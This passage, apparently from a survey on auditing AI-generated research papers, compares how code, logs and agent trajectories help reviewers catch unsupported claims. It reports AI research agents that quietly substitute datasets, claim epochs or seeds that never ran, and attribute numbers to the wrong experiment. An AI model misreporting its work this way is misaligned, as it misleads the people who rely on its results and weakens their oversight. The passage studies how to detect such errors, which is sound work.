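The full test set had 10,000 strings. With that many, an accuracy near 70% typically varies by only about half a percentage point through chance, so a reader would take a one-point gain for a small but real improvement. If the system had tested on only 500 strings, the typical variation would be about two points, and a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Because the paper doesn't report how many strings were tested, readers could mistake chance variation for an improvement.

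The line of code that takes the sample is strong evidence, but it may not be enough. A script can load the full dataset in one branch and generate substitute data in another when loading fails, so an auditor needs the log to know which branch ran. The code and log may still not explain why the system changed the data. In another run, however, where Agent Laboratory had made its own dataset, Luo and colleagues found in the logs that it did so to speed up training or prototyping.

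### A real number in the wrong place

A misattributed number creates a different difficulty, because searching the files for it seems to confirm the claim.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators give each of 256 numbers one of four labels. The annotators saw the number's context in the paper and the three result entries that matched it best, and they could consult other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
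|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The team had deliberately sampled many numbers that its automatic checker had certified, and after correcting for this, it put the share at 81%. The six "not found" numbers weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

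The errors would be hard to spot in the text. One paper reported a relative error of 0.045, but that number was the standard deviation from a different ablation run. Another credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. A third reported that a quantum computation needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

The team's checker compares the claim's context with the label on each stored result by counting shared words:

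score = shared words / (√(words in the claim's context or the entry) × √(words in the claim's context))

For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found a matching value under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

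| What the checker requires | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| The value occurs somewhere in the files | 50 | 158 |
| The words around it match too | 8 | 95 |
| The value also beats ten slightly altered versions of itself | 7 | 78 |

The files were the same in each row. Nearly all of the improvement came from reading the labels, which also led to many sound numbers being rejected. Comparing a value with altered versions of it guards against a different error, in which an invented number happens to match something in the files. This step lowered the acceptance rate for values the team had deliberately made wrong from 18.9% to 1.3%.

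As an alternative, the team tried a language model, which accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

Both annotators belonged to the research team, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.89 only after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. The study covers one benchmark. It shows where the evidence for these errors lies, but without a manuscript-only arm it can't measure how much access to code and logs improves detection.

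### What code, logs and the agent's decisions each add

Auditors can check a paper's method in its code, so code is the natural place to look for leakage or a missing component. It is weaker evidence about results. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that reproduced a claimed number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave identical repositories. An auditor needs evidence from the run to tell the two apart.

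Logs and result files show what was actually run. The judge in *Into the Unknown* faulted one paper for claiming 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, and another for claiming ten seeds when only nine had run. A script set to 400 epochs would have seemed to confirm the first claim.

The rest of the trace, often called the trajectory, contains the agent's plans, actions and reasons. It matters most when the same code and results could come from either proper or improper choices. An auditor may need it to learn whether a system looked at test scores before choosing a run, or whether it replaced a dataset to save time or because a file was missing. To find some flaws, an auditor must piece together several steps, as with the deleted warning about reused validation data that Queen and colleagues' auditor missed.

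Detecting post-hoc selection also requires a complete history. If somebody deletes the failed runs, the remaining logs look like a small, tidy experiment. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes traces that link each claim to its evidence. It suggests append-only records and hash chains that make later changes detectable. These would help an auditor tell whether a file is missing or a step never happened.

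The same proposal suggests reviewing generated manuscripts with and without such traces. The measures would include how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims and how much they agree on the causes of failures. The control would use the best existing records, so that a weak comparison wouldn't make the new format look better than it is. There are no results from this test yet.

No published comparison devoted to AI-generated papers appears to separate the contributions of code, logs and trajectory. Two ablations on other collections come closest, one removing the paper and the other removing the ability to run the code.

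### Removing the paper

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could predict the problems that real users had reported as "issues" on GitHub when trying to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agents read each paper and its repository, with the issues hidden, and did not run anything. A language model then compared each agent's top ten findings with the hidden issues.

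For the ablation, the team used GPT-5.5 on 280 papers from ICLR 2026, with 997 issues between them.

| Measure | Code only | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Issues matched exactly | 20.9% | 25.4% |
| Issues matched exactly or in general terms | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one exact match | 50.7% | 59.7% |

Adding the paper led to about 45 more exact matches but hardly changed the looser measure. The code was usually enough to find the general area of a problem, and the paper helped the agent identify the specific flaw, for instance by showing which dataset or evaluation the code was supposed to use.

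Both arms had the code, so this comparison is the reverse of Luo and colleagues' and can't show how much code adds to a manuscript. The answer key is also biased towards code, since the people who filed the issues were trying to use the code, and many of their complaints were about practical obstacles to running it.

The agents were best at finding faulty or incomplete set-ups. They were worse at finding crashes late in a run and experiments that finish but produce the wrong number. Li and colleagues explain that finding these often requires running the code or comparing its output with the paper.

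### Removing execution

Yue and colleagues used the 28 papers in their collection that had repositories to test the value of running code. The collection of 300 includes 52 AI-generated papers, so some of the 28 may be AI-generated.

| Measure | With execution | Without execution |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or questionable claims accepted as supported, of 510 | 6.5% (about 33) | 8.0% (about 41) |
| Supported claims accepted, of 680 | 80.0% (544) | 76.8% (about 522) |

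Execution prevented about eight wrong acceptances and let FactReview confirm about 22 more sound claims. These gains are modest, but most of the papers had no chance to benefit, because even after repairs only 14 of the 28 completed an experiment, and only eight produced a result that matched a claim's conditions closely enough to serve as evidence. If failed runs didn't influence the verdicts, the entire gain came from those eight papers, and their average gain was considerably larger than the average across all 28.

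Rerunning the code tests whether it can produce a similar result now, while the original logs record what happened in the run that produced the reported result.

Neither ablation varied access to the original logs. For the 20 papers where FactReview got no usable evidence from execution, a complete log could have let it check the reported numbers without rerunning the experiments.
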